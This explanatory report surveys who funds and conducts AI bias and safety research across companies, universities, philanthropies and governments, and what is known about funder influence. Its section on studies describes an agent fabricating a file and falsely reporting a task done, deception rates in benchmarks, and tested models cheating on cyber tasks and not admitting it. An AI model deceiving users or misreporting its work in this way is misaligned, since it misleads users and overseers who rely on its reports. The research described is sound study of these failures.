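# Where AI bias and safety research is funded and done: universities, companies and the bodies between them

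## Bias research, safety research and the institutions that do them

Most people who study the harms of artificial intelligence (AI) work in one of two fields. Bias research detects, explains or reduces unjustified differences in how an AI system treats or depicts groups of people. AI safety research aims to prevent serious harm from AI systems, including misuse, such as using a model to help build a weapon or break into a network, and systems that act against their developers' intentions. Companies that build AI, universities, nonprofits, government institutes and fellowship programmes do both kinds of research, but they differ in how freely researchers can choose their questions and publish the answers.

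Academics usually treat bias research as part of "AI ethics", which also covers privacy, labour and accountability. Companies tend to use "responsible AI" for work on the ethical, social and legal effects of their products, including bias.

### One study of each kind

*Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) tested three commercial products, from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++, that label a photographed face as male or female. In two existing collections of face photographs, 79.6% and 86.2% of the people had lighter skin, so a product could fail badly on darker faces and still score well. Buolamwini and Gebru therefore built their own set from the official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. They chose these countries for their range of skin tones and high share of women in parliament. A dermatologist assigned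 the final skin type for each face on a six-point scale.

Overall, the products classified 87.9% to 93.7% of faces correctly, but their error rates varied widely when faces were split by both sex and skin type. Microsoft's product had an error rate of 0.0% for lighter-skinned men and 20.8% for darker-skinned women. The corresponding rates were 0.3% and 34.7% for IBM's product, and 0.8% and 34.5% for Face++. Poorer photographs from the African parliaments might have explained the gap, so Buolamwini and Gebru repeated the comparison on the South African portraits alone, which were consistent in quality and covered both skin groups. Error rates for darker-skinned women still ranged from 23.8% to 36.0%, far above those for every other group. Buolamwini and Gebru were more cautious about the cause, noting that darker skin may go along with face shapes or styles of presentation that were scarce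 in the training data, which none of the companies had disclosed.

The face audit needed only one label per photograph, but a safety test of a current language model has to follow the model's conduct over a whole task. *AgentDecept* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested agents, meaning language models that carry out tasks by operating software, on simulated e-mail, shopping and payment services. Each of its 477 task variants adds some pressure: an order from an authority, a threat to the agent's future use, a sponsor's preference, a corrupted file, a user's mistaken premise, or a limit on how many queries the agent can make. In every variant, the agent can still act honestly. Another language model, the auditor, compares the agent's report to the user with a log of what the agent saw and did. False claims, evasive wording and silence about a known problem count as deception, but an honest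 report of failure does not.

In one task, the user wanted a return label forwarded to a friend, but the attachment was unreadable. One agent reported the problem. Another, which scored higher for task completion, wrote its own text file under the original filename, emailed it, and reported that it had sent the printable label.

Across nine models, the share of runs that the auditor judged deceptive, excluding those it could not decide, ranged from 0% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 to 24.8% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had a rate of 1.7%. This ranking is not settled, because *DecepEval* (Xu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), a second deception test published the same month, gave different results. On its long tasks with no inducement to deceive, Claude Opus 5 had the highest rate of the nine models tested, at 58.3%. With an inducement, its rate rose to 83.3%. OpenAI's GPT-5.6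 Sol, which had a rate of 15.0% in AgentDecept, had rates of 1.5% without an inducement and 47.8% with one on the *DecepEval* long tasks.

The two tests use different tasks, definitions of deception and judge models. AgentDecept's judge, Gemini 3.8 Flash, is also one of the nine models being tested. Buolamwini and Gebru's measurements were easier to make because they had a label for every face before the software ran. In deception tests, someone has to decide what counts as deception, and that decision can change the results substantially.

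### Who runs a test and where the result appears

All three studies are evaluations, structured tests of what an AI system can do, tends to do, or does to people. In a first-party evaluation, the company or group that built the system runs and reports the test. In a third-party evaluation, people outside the developer run it, with or without the developer's cooperation. Gender Shades doesn't fit neatly into either category, since Gebru worked at Microsoft Research and Microsoft's product was one of the three tested. Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, had the same problem classifying 20 of the 248 post-release sources they reviewed. They counted a developer's results on its own model as first-party and those on other companies' models as third-party.

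Developers report many results from testing their own models in a system card, a document published with a new model that describes its tests and known risks. A company can publish a system card without outside approval. Academic papers usually go through peer review, in which other researchers in the field read a paper before a conference or journal accepts it. Reviewers check the reasoning and methods but seldom rerun the experiment.

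### Five settings

The table gives the usual arrangement in each kind of institution. Individual contracts vary a good deal, and the last column covers only formal power.

| Setting | Who employs the researcher | Who sets the question | Who can stop publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company team | The developer or another technology company | Managers, with more or less room for the researcher's own ideas | The company, through its internal publication review |
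| University | The university, often on grant money | The researcher or supervisor, within what grants will support | Normally nobody outside the research team, unless a sponsor's or data provider's contract says otherwise |
| Nonprofit | The nonprofit | Its leadership, within the terms of its grants | Its leadership, and a developer where access came with a confidentiality agreement |
| Government institute | A ministry or agency | Ministers set the remit and staff choose tests within it | The ministry, and a developer where an access agreement gives it a say |
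| Fellowship programme | Often nobody in the full sense: the fellow lives on a stipend for some months | The fellow and a mentor together | The programme or the mentor's institution, if the work depends on its models or data |

Papers often involve more than one kind of institution. Joy Buolamwini was at the MIT Media Lab when she and Gebru tested the face products. The paper by Zhang and colleagues has eight authors, three at the University of California, Santa Barbara, and five at the online marketplace eBay. Silva's *Whose Safety?* (2026) came mainly from a fellowship at the group Black in AI Safety & Ethics, and its second author, Serena Oduro, works at Data & Society, a nonprofit research institute in New York. Some outside evaluators now work within a developer, with nearly the same access as an employee.

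Control over research questions is easiest to see in government. Britain's AI Security Institute is a directorate of the science ministry, so ministers decide what it is for. It began in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, and Meyer (2025) recalled in Fortune that it then had a partial focus on societal risks such as misinformation and bias. When the ministry renamed it in February 2025, ministers announced in a press release, the UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, that the institute would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech". Ten days later, a minister said in a written statement (Parallel Parliament, *Monday 24th February 2025*, 2025) that the new name reflected priorities the team had always had, and that the department dealt with bias in other places, such as its fairness innovation challenge. That does not fit well with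 Meyer's description of the earlier remit.

The institute's recent tests are safety tests. Its staff had models act as research assistants in a simulated AI company and checked whether they tried to sabotage safety research (*UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, 2026). Constantin (2026) reported in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* that in July 2026 the institute found cheating on cyber tasks in all five models it examined, and that most of the models did not admit it when asked.

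However, ministers may be unable to get answers to the questions they set. The institute can test a model before release only if the company hands it over, and Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, passed on reports that the institute would not get access to new models from those two companies. According to *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), no British rule requires anyone to tell Parliament or the public when a company declines.

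### Two communities

Bias researchers and safety researchers mostly do not work together, although they study the same kinds of systems at the same kinds of institutions.

Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, collected 102,329 papers from twelve conferences on machine learning, language processing, and AI ethics and security, covering 2020 to 2025. They searched the papers for 114 safety terms and 102 ethics terms, then used a language model to remove those mainly about something else. That left 6,442 papers by 20,690 authors. They scored each paper by dividing the number of safety terms it matched by the total number of terms it matched, so 1 means purely safety and 0 means purely ethics. By this measure, 44.6% of the papers were purely safety, 45.9% were purely ethics and 9.5% were mixed.

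Roytburg and Miller scored authors in the same way and looked at who writes with whom, keeping only the 4,564 authors with at least two papers. In 83.1% of collaborations, both authors came from the same camp. Without the 400 best-connected authors, the figure rose to 90.7%.

Roytburg and Miller have weaker evidence for their further claim that contact between the fields depends on a handful of people. The best-connected 1% of authors lie on 58.0% of the shortest co-authorship paths from one field to the other. But when Roytburg and Miller shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random, the figure was still 52.9%, so most of this concentration seems to come from the shape of the co-authorship network rather than the divide between the fields. The fields also overlap to some extent. Among authors with two or more papers, 51.0% were mixed. One term from the other field's list is enough to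 count as mixed, and "transparency" is on the ethics list while "AI transparency" is on the safety list. Still, the figure suggests that a sizeable middle group uses some of both vocabularies.

The distance between safety and ethics research is partly intellectual. Roytburg and Miller trace safety research to philosophical arguments about extinction and to a 2016 technical agenda, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, and ethics research to critical theory and the social study of technology. Ethics researchers object that attention to improbable catastrophes draws money and talent away from harms that marginalised people already suffer. Safety researchers usually reply that no other problem matters if humanity is extinct. Silva answers that this weighing depends on who gets to define a catastrophe. Researchers on the engineering side object that calls for justice or inclusion rarely specify what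 anyone should change in a model.

Silva also measured how the two fields have grown, using language models to classify 69,290 papers accepted at ten conferences. Safety papers rose from 34 in 2020 (0.5% of those accepted) to 1,282 in 2025 (6.4%). Ethics papers stayed between 5% and 7% of the total and were at 6.0% in 2025, when safety overtook them. Bias work is the largest part of ethics research, with fairness and discrimination making up 42.1% of ethics papers over the six years.

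The amount of safety research depends heavily on how it is defined. Silva counted work on aligning, interpreting or securing highly capable systems, and put the robustness of narrower models in a separate class. Among papers that appear in both datasets, Silva's classification agreed with 81.1% of Roytburg and Miller's ethics labels but only 27.3% of their safety labels. The steep rise is therefore in research on the most capable systems. Even within that narrower class, work like AgentDecept is rare at these conferences. Interpretability (working out what happens inside a model), red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weak points) and alignment training account for 72% of safety papers. Scheming and deception, dangerous capabilities, biological risk and methods for controlling untrustworthy models together account for 28 of 2,182 papers. Neither study covers company reports or preprints,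 which may contain more of that work.

Research on racial harm did not share in the growth. Silva found 254 papers that focus on race, and 55% of them appeared at three specialist ethics conferences that publish 2.5% of all the papers in the study. The general machine-learning and language-processing conferences published 97.1% of the safety papers. Some of this split comes from Silva's rules, which classify most work on social bias in language models as ethics. Two other counts do not depend on those rules in the same way. Only 8 of the 2,182 safety papers mention race in their abstracts, and only 3 of the 254 race-focused papers use safety vocabulary to describe the harm.

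Safety and ethics papers also use different evidence. About 1% of safety papers study human participants, compared with roughly 10% of ethics papers. Most safety papers (93.8%) rely on automated scores. Harm to people or social groups comes up in 11.3% of safety abstracts and 77.8% of ethics abstracts.

Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, make a similar distinction in their policies. Their published frameworks specify which findings should trigger extra safeguards, and Silva notes that the frameworks converge on weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. Most contain no trigger for discrimination. Silva names NVIDIA and Cohere as exceptions. NVIDIA requires an AI ethics committee to review "unlawful discrimination at scale", and Cohere's framework covers discriminatory outcomes in ordinary use.

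## Who pays for the research

Money for bias and safety research comes from companies' own budgets, company gifts, philanthropy and governments. Philanthropists give far more to safety research than to bias research, and their safety funding has grown very quickly since 2024. The US government supported a good deal of bias research until 2025, when it began cancelling grants and rewriting instructions. Companies' spending on their own researchers may be the largest source, but they do not publish the figures.

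### Company budgets

In a company, managers decide how many people and how much computing power a research team gets, and the researchers do not apply for grants. A project starts when a manager requests it or accepts a proposal. The funding has no fixed term, so it can last for years or end at the next reorganisation.

Frontier developers generally do not disclose how much of their research spending goes to safety or responsible AI. Wojciech Zaremba wrote in *Resilience in the age of AI* that AI companies are investing "substantial resources" in model safety, but he gave no figure. Zaremba co-founded OpenAI and now runs a grant programme at the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that owns a large stake in the company.

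Even if a company published its spending on safety research, the figure might not be very informative, because some of that research is also ordinary product work. Training a chatbot to refuse a request for a nerve-agent recipe is both, so a company could defend a large total or a small one. Bias research is also hard to separate from product work. Gender Shades found that two products misclassified a third of darker-skinned women, which made them both unfair and inaccurate.

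### Company gifts to outside researchers

Companies announce their gifts, so this money is easier to trace. Most recent gifts are for safety, and they are small compared with what the large philanthropies give.

In February 2026, OpenAI committed $7.5 million to the Alignment Project, according to Business Today's *OpenAI commits $7.5 million to independent AI alignment research fund* (2026). Britain's AI Security Institute created the fund, which supports research on making AI systems act as people intend. An outside organisation, Renaissance Philanthropy, administers OpenAI's grant.

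Companies can also pool their gifts. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI set up the AI Safety Fund with philanthropic partners in late 2023, and it totals just over $10 million, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*. The same four companies founded the Forum, an industry body. The Meridian Institute, an outside nonprofit, ran the fund at first but announced in June 2025 that it was winding down.

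Some research support comes in kind rather than in cash. In August 2026 the developer Thinking Machines Lab offered safety researchers up to $50,000 each in credits for Tinker, its service for training models. The credits are for work on open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. The company's *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026) suggests research directions but doesn't limit researchers to them. The main restriction is that the support comes as Tinker credits, which can't pay a salary.

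Other conditions concern publication. OpenAI pledged $2 million in November 2026 to a research network on AI and children. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI pledges $2 million for research on AI and child safety* (2026), the research teams keep control of their conclusions and will publish negative or inconclusive findings. Such terms protect a study once it is under way, but they don't affect which studies get started.

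Zaremba reported in 2026 that the OpenAI Foundation was finalising more than $130 million in grants for "AI resilience", which covers cybersecurity, model safety, defence against engineered pandemics and the effects of AI on young people, but does not list bias as an area. The foundation also plans to spend $25 billion "in the years ahead", but that sum includes medical research, and the foundation has not published a breakdown. It is a charity in form, but much of its wealth depends on the value of OpenAI.

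### The NSF and Amazon programme on fairness

In 2019 Amazon and the US National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds much of the country's academic computer science, announced a joint programme on fairness in AI. Each committed up to $10 million over three years, according to ASME's *National Science Foundation and Amazon Team up to Pursue Fairness*. The first two rounds produced 21 grants and the third another 13, according to Amazon Science's *U.S. National Science Foundation, in collaboration with Amazon*.

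For the third round, NSF offered $600,000 to $1 million per project for up to three years. It expected to make 10 to 12 awards from a budget of $7.6 million. Researchers at US universities and nonprofits could propose their own topics, such as detecting bias in a system while it runs or proving that two definitions of fairness can't both hold.

NSF alone chose the winners, through its usual peer review, as NSF official Henry Kautz explained in Nextgov's *How NSF and Amazon Are Collectively Tackling Artificial Intelligence-Based Bias* (2021). NSF paid its share to the winners, and Amazon sent its contribution separately and offered them advice. People who worked for Amazon could join a project only if their main job was elsewhere, and only in that role.

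Under this arrangement Amazon took no part in choosing between proposals, but the two partners jointly presented the call, which set out what counted as a fairness project. Every project had to "show computational innovation" and have a lead researcher with computer science expertise. A sociologist who wanted to ask whether companies should sell face recognition at all would have struggled to qualify. Grant holders also had to budget for up to two meetings a year with other researchers, government and industry, one of them probably in Seattle, where Amazon has its headquarters.

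NSF's award records show only the agency's share of the programme's funding, according to its *Notice for Fairness in Artificial Intelligence in Collaboration with Amazon*, so adding them up gives too low a total.

In 2023 NSF made a similar arrangement for safety research. Its partner was Open Philanthropy, already the largest donor in the field.

### Philanthropy for safety research

Open Philanthropy renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025. Most of its money comes from Good Ventures, the foundation of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Coefficient Giving committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and building up the field in 2024, and $351 million in 2025. In 2026 it was on track to commit more than $1 billion, including $352 million in August, according to its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*.

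Coefficient finds projects in three ways. It responds to proposals, often after publishing a call for them; it renews grants to groups that have done well; and it looks for gaps, recruits a founder and helps start a new organisation. Its staff have shifted towards the third method and closed one of their open calls to make time for it, according to *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a recruitment post from spring 2026. The third method gives Coefficient more say over the topic than NSF had in the fairness programme, where every idea came from an applicant.

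Decisions can be fast. A typical grant needs approval from the staff member who investigated it and one other person. Coefficient Giving approved $10 million for the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman to start a safety institute 12 days after their first conversation. Large grants tend to last two or three years. Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to control untrustworthy models, is due to get more than $70 million over two years. Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, is due to get $68 million over three years. The largest safety grant so far is $160 million for Resolution, a new organisation for alignment research.

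Coefficient's giving is limited more by staff time than by money. A commenter on the recruitment post doubted this and named five established organisations that could each use another $10 million. The post's author replied that Coefficient lacks the time to keep reviewing every group's needs, and that some of the possible spending falls below its standard. He added that some groups leave a funding gap on purpose because they want other donors, whose money is scarcer.

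The *AI safety funder bulletin*, a 2026 digest for people seeking grants, gives rough figures for eleven safety funders. Coefficient accounts for over 70% of their combined giving in 2025 and a little over half of what they expected to give in 2026. The next largest, the donor adviser Longview Philanthropy, directed about $60 million in 2025 and was on track for $350 million. Many of these numbers are estimates, and some grants may be counted twice. The digest puts Coefficient's 2025 total at $400 million, not $351 million, perhaps because it counts public grants from a broader set of funds.

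Funding acknowledgements in published papers show the same concentration. One count covered 2,328 safety papers accepted from 2019 to 2026 at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, the three largest machine-learning conferences. Open Philanthropy is listed as a funder in 120 of them. The next most common philanthropic funders are the Long-Term Future Fund, listed in 10, and the Future of Life Institute, listed in 8.

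However, 120 papers is only about 5% of the total. The count missed some credits because it used a fixed list of safety organisations and funders and searched only part of each paper, but only about 600 papers had a detected link to anyone on the list. In 2026, 150 of 954 did. Most of the growth in conference papers on safety therefore seems to come from researchers the specialist funders do not pay. Coefficient's influence is probably greater among nonprofits, which often publish reports that this kind of count leaves out.

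The Survival and Flourishing Fund organises grants for Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. In 2025 it asked twelve evaluators to judge the applications. Each evaluator entered a curve for every applicant, showing how much good they thought another dollar would do at each level of funding. Tallinn entered similar curves for how far he wanted to defer to each evaluator. Software combined the curves into recommended amounts, which Tallinn could adjust. A round takes six to eight months, though small advance grants usually arrive within a month of approval. Grantees must normally release their work as open source.

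The Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended $34.33 million in its 2025 round, according to its *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement*. The round had a separate "fairness track" with three evaluators, who recommended $1.8 million, less than the fund had planned. The fund uses "fairness" to cover more than bias research. Its *SFF 2026 S-Process Grant Round Application Announcement* includes unfair discrimination, monopoly power and poorer countries' access to AI under that heading. The fairness evaluators' largest recommendation, $318,000, was for the Centre for the Governance of AI, a policy institute. A responsible AI laboratory at Cornell University got $170,000, all of it recommended by the fairness evaluators.

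Small projects could also get money from the Long-Term Future Fund, which made more than 820 grants worth just under $35 million from 2017, an average of about $43,000 each. It often paid individuals who had no institution behind them. In August 2026 its managers announced that they would close the fund. *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* explains that they had other work they thought more valuable. Grants to individuals and companies had also created legal trouble for the fund's host, the Centre for Effective Altruism. That charity is part of effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with a given amount of money.

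About $2.8 million of the remaining money is to go to existing applicants and similar projects, and $0.9 million to a successor, the Transformative AI Fund. The fund takes applications at any time and expects most grants to be below $150,000, according to *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund*. The fund's organisers argue that large funders rarely make first grants of $25,000, although new organisations often need one to grow enough to interest them.

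### Philanthropy for ethics research

The main funders of ethics research are older foundations with broad social aims, such as Ford, MacArthur and Omidyar Network. The Alfred P. Sloan Foundation is closer to a science funder and mostly supports academics. Programme staff usually choose projects under a theme such as democracy or workers' rights, and grants often last one to three years. Bias research competes for this money with legal advocacy, journalism and community organising.

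Ten foundations, including Ford, MacArthur and Omidyar Network, launched Humanity AI, a joint initiative, in October 2025 and pledged $500 million over five years. That averages $100 million a year, about a tenth of what Coefficient expected to commit to safety in 2026. The comparison overstates funding for bias research, because the $500 million also has to cover education, the arts, labour and security.

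Individual grants differ just as much. Timnit Gebru, co-author of Gender Shades, founded the Distributed AI Research Institute in 2021 with $3.7 million from Ford, MacArthur and three other foundations. Redwood's latest grant is about nineteen times that amount.

### What happened when a donor failed

Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange, FTX, launched a charitable arm called the FTX Future Fund in February 2022. By mid-2022 the fund had made 262 grants and investments worth about $132 million, including roughly $20 million for AI. It moved quickly by giving more than 100 people their own budgets to hand out, and typically reviewed their choices within 72 hours.

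FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November 2022, and the fund's staff resigned the same day. According to a Reuters report summarised by the American Bankruptcy Institute, some researchers at leading universities never received money the fund had promised them, and others tried to repay grants before a court could order them to. A bankrupt company's estate can sue to recover payments made before the collapse. A court later convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud.

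Effective Ventures, a pair of charities that housed several effective altruism projects, paid FTX's bankruptcy estate $26.8 million. This was everything it had received from FTX and its foundation in 2022, according to *EV updates FTX settlement and the future of EV*. *The FTX bankruptcy statute of limitations has expired* notes that the estate had until November 2024 to bring new claims against grantees. A small group could therefore go two years without knowing whether it would have to return money it had already spent on salaries.

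Having several donors spreads a research group's funding, but less evenly than a list of names suggests. The safety nonprofit FAR.AI secured more than $30 million in commitments in 2025 from supporters including Coefficient, Schmidt Sciences and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, according to *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026). The Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended only $919,000 for it that year, and $719,000 of this depended on FAR.AI raising matching money elsewhere. The fund designed these matching pledges to make its grantees less dependent on any one donor.

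Donations for AI safety may soon depend on AI share prices, because much of the money expected next would come from people who own shares in AI companies. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, put the possible sum at $40 billion a year and tied it to two stock-market listings. Anthropic went public in November 2026, as the Associated Press reported in *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever*. If AI shares fell sharply, donors would have less to give just when the companies had reason to cut their own safety teams.

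### Governments

Governments fund research through grants, public institutes with their own staff and, in some countries, free computing time. Researchers generally propose the topics for grants, and expert reviewers rank the proposals. Officials set the agenda at the institutes. Both grants and institutes depend on the priorities of the government of the day, and in 2025 the American and British governments moved away from research on bias.

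NSF announced in April 2025 that it had terminated awards that did not fit its priorities, including awards on diversity, equity and inclusion and on misinformation. It went on to cancel well over 1,000 grants. It said this was because its work should create opportunities for all Americans and not favour some groups over others. Bias research was at risk because it compares results by race and sex, so its grant descriptions share many words with those of diversity programmes. Senator Ted Cruz's staff had already used keyword searches to list more than 3,400 NSF grants they considered ideological. How much AI bias research NSF cancelled is unclear.

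Sixteen states sued NSF in May 2025, arguing that Congress had required the agency to bring under-represented groups into science and that it couldn't drop that duty on its own. NSF had described its mission similarly four years earlier, when it and Amazon encouraged fairness proposals from institutions serving such groups. A federal judge in New York declined to restore the grants while the states' case went on, but a judge in California ordered NSF and other agencies to reinstate grants to University of California researchers.

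In March 2025, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which writes technical standards for the US government, changed its instructions to outside groups working with its AI Safety Institute. Will Knight reported in Wired that NIST dropped "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from the skills it wanted in these partners, and asked them to prioritize reducing "ideological bias". The partners worked under a cooperation agreement and received no grant, so the change affected the research agenda more than anyone's budget.

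"Ideological bias" means a political slant in a model's answers, which most bias research does not examine. The administration argued that developers had built political views into their models, and that such bias hindered human flourishing and economic competitiveness. One researcher who worked with the institute told Wired that ignoring the kind of bias researchers have traditionally studied could let discriminatory systems go unchecked.

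In June 2025 the Commerce Department renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said that officials had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation. The new name left out "safety", but the centre kept much of its safety work. It was to test models for risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, and in its AI Action Plan of July 2025 the administration called for research on interpretability and on controlling AI systems. In the same plan, the administration told NIST to remove references to diversity, equity and inclusion from its guidance on AI risk, and fairness research had no comparable security argument in its favour.

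Britain's AI Security Institute has described its budget as £66 million a year. In February 2025, ministers ruled out work on bias at the institute, saying they wanted it to concentrate on serious risks with security implications, including weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, objected that the narrower remit could leave a range of harms unaddressed. Ministers defended the decision by pointing to other work on bias by the institute's parent department, but that work has not had a budget or staff on the institute's scale.

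The institute also funds outside researchers. Its Alignment Project began in July 2025 with £15 million, before OpenAI added its gift, and offered up to £1 million per project.

The table gives typical terms.

| Source of money | Typical duration | Who picks the topic | Which field gains more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company's own budget | No fixed term; managers can end it at any time | Managers, sometimes from a researcher's proposal | Unknown, since companies publish no breakdown |
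| Company gifts | One-off credits or project grants | Researchers, within the company's theme | Safety, in most gifts since 2023 |
| Joint NSF and Amazon programme | Up to three years | Researchers, within a joint call; NSF chose the winners | Bias |
| Safety philanthropies | A few months for small grants; two or three years for large ones | Funder's staff or evaluators, from applications or their own plans | Safety, by a wide margin |
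| Ethics foundations | Often one to three years | Foundation staff, within a social theme | Bias, alongside much other work |
| US government grants | Often up to three years, but the agency may terminate early | Researchers, within a call; reviewers rank the proposals | Bias had substantial support before 2025; safety has had the better prospects since |
| Government institutes | As long as ministers renew the budget | Ministers set the remit and staff choose within it | Safety, especially where it touches national security |

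## Whether funders change what researchers study and conclude

In drug research, studies that a manufacturer pays for favour its product more often than other studies do. Nobody seems to have measured a comparable effect in AI. Most studies of AI research count financial ties between companies and academics, which are common, and a few look at topics or citations. There is even less evidence on philanthropy. Several authors have described how a small group of donors helped build the safety field, but have not tested whether the money affected its findings.

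### Three ways money can act

Suppose a company that sells face recognition funds ten academics who study it, and their papers are more favourable to the product than other people's. This could be due to selection, if the company picked academics who already thought well of the technology and none of them changed their minds. It could also be due to steering, if the academics moved towards questions the company liked, such as how to improve accuracy on darker skin, and away from whether the police should use the product at all. Or the money may have altered their conclusions, so that they gave a more favourable answer to the same question than they would have without it.

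Different evidence would support each explanation. Under selection, the academics' papers were already favourable before the first payment. Under steering, the academics would change topics after the payment, and the best test would compare them with applicants the company narrowly rejected. Detecting altered conclusions requires comparing how researchers with different funders answer the same question. Counting the academics who take company money can't distinguish between the three explanations.

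Funders can mislead a whole field just by selecting which scientists to support, even though this sounds like the most innocent kind of influence. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from heart medicine. Drug companies funded scientists whose methods tended to show that drugs for irregular heartbeat were safe and effective. Those scientists often became prominent because of the funding, and their methods spread as a result.

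### The evidence from drug trials

The main evidence on conclusions comes from Cochrane's *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (2017), a review of 75 papers that compared company-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with other studies. Sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely to find that the product worked and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion. If half of the other studies reached a favourable conclusion, about two-thirds of the sponsored ones would. Cochrane rated the quality of the evidence as moderate for results and low for conclusions.

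The sponsored studies looked no worse on the usual checks and were better at blinding, which means keeping patients and doctors from knowing who gets which treatment. However, their conclusions agreed with their own results less often. The reviewers list possible causes in the University of Sydney's *Industry funding biases drug study findings* (2017), from how a sponsor frames the question to "spin" in the write-up.

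The difference could also arise if companies sponsor trials of better drugs. *Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy* (Oostrom, 2024) addresses this by comparing trials of the same antidepressants and antipsychotics under different funders. For example, the antidepressant Effexor did better than Prozac in 12 of the 14 trials funded by its manufacturer, Wyeth, but in only one of three trials with other funders. Across all the drugs, a drug looked 49% more effective when its manufacturer sponsored the trial.

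Oostrom found that trial length, dose and the kinds of patients explained little of the gap, but adding unpublished trials removed most of it. Manufacturers' trials were more likely to be published when the manufacturer's drug did well, so the published record would have been too favourable even if each team had reported its own trial honestly.

### Ties between companies and AI researchers

Abdalla and Abdalla (2020), in *The Grey Hoodie Project*, searched the CVs and personal websites of 267 computer science professors at Toronto, MIT, Stanford and Berkeley for grants and awards from 14 large technology companies. Of the 149 whose funding they could establish, 77 (52%) had received money directly from at least one of the companies. The share was 58% (19 of 33) among those who had published at least one paper on AI ethics or fairness since 2015. Including PhD funding and past employment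 raised it to 32 of 33.

The 97% figure counts an internship decades ago as much as a current grant, and it leaves out 16 ethics researchers whose ties Abdalla and Abdalla couldn't establish. Their tables also cover professors working on AI of any kind. Of the 83 with known funding, 48 had received company money, or 58%, the same share as among the ethics researchers. Companies therefore do not seem to have favoured ethics researchers over other AI researchers, at least at these four universities.

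Abdalla and Abdalla also examined 17 commentaries that *Nature* and *Science* published on the social effects of AI. Ten had at least one author with a past or present financial tie to one of the companies. Like the figures for professors, this count measures ties, not topics or conclusions.

They base their argument that the ties matter on a comparison with tobacco companies' funding of research. In 1954, after the public had learned of reports linking smoking to lung cancer, American tobacco companies set up a joint research council with distinguished scientists on its advisory board. It gave researchers hundreds of millions of dollars, mostly for work unrelated to the health effects of tobacco. Lawyers often decided what to fund. They rejected proposals that acknowledged the dangers of smoking and looked for projects that blamed lung cancer on something else, such as keeping pet birds.

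The public learned of these motives only through litigation, and Abdalla and Abdalla accept that they can't show similar intent at technology companies. They argue that company money distorts research anyway, because academics adapt their proposals to what a funder is likely to accept, but their data do not test whether this happens. Their comparison of the NSF and Amazon fairness programme to the tobacco industry's grants is also weak, because Amazon had no part in choosing the winners.

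*Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (Gnewuch and Ruas, 2025) used a stricter definition of a tie, counting a paper only if it acknowledged money from a company. Among 49,811 papers from ten AI conferences between 1998 and 2022, the share that did so rose from 4% in 2016 to 11% in 2020, then fell to 9% in 2022. Gnewuch and Ruas suggest the share fell because companies had begun to release more work on their own websites and as preprints.

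Counting authors' employers gives much higher figures. Bosten and Kleinberg (2025), in *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024*, found a company-affiliated author on 27.65% of 58,687 language-processing papers, and on more than a third of those from 2024. They call every such affiliation a conflict of interest but do not claim that it changed the work.

In Gnewuch and Ruas's data, company-funded papers have a median of 86 citations, compared with 44 for papers with public or charitable funding and 10 for papers that credit no funder. This may be because companies pick strong researchers, or pay for tools and datasets that are then widely cited. The correlation between funding type and citations is weak, at 0.133, which corresponds to about 2% of the variation in citations, not the 13.3% that Gnewuch and Ruas give.

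The full title of their paper also refers to "greater insularity", but the evidence for this is thin. Company-funded papers cite one another about two percentage points more than the average across funding types, but the tendency to cite papers of the same type is stronger among publicly funded papers and among unfunded ones. The spread of subjects is similar across funding types. The ten most-cited fields receive 77% of the citations in company-funded papers, 75% in papers with other funding and 72% in unfunded ones. This is a crude measure of topic, and Gnewuch and Ruas did not examine the papers' conclusions.

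### A company-funded audit

*Confronting Power and Corporate Capture at the FAccT Conference* (Young, Katell and Krafft, 2022) examines a case that can show how a funder shapes a research question. The case is a paper from the 2021 meeting of FAccT, a leading conference on fairness in computing. The paper audited Pymetrics software that scores job applicants by how closely they resemble an employer's successful staff.

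Pymetrics paid the auditors, a team at Northeastern University, let them see its source code and set the criteria for the audit. Four of the paper's eight authors worked for the company, including its chief executive. The audit tested whether the software met a US hiring guideline, under which the selection rate for any race, sex or ethnic group should be at least four-fifths of the highest group's rate. The software passed, and Pymetrics later advertised it as "independently audited".

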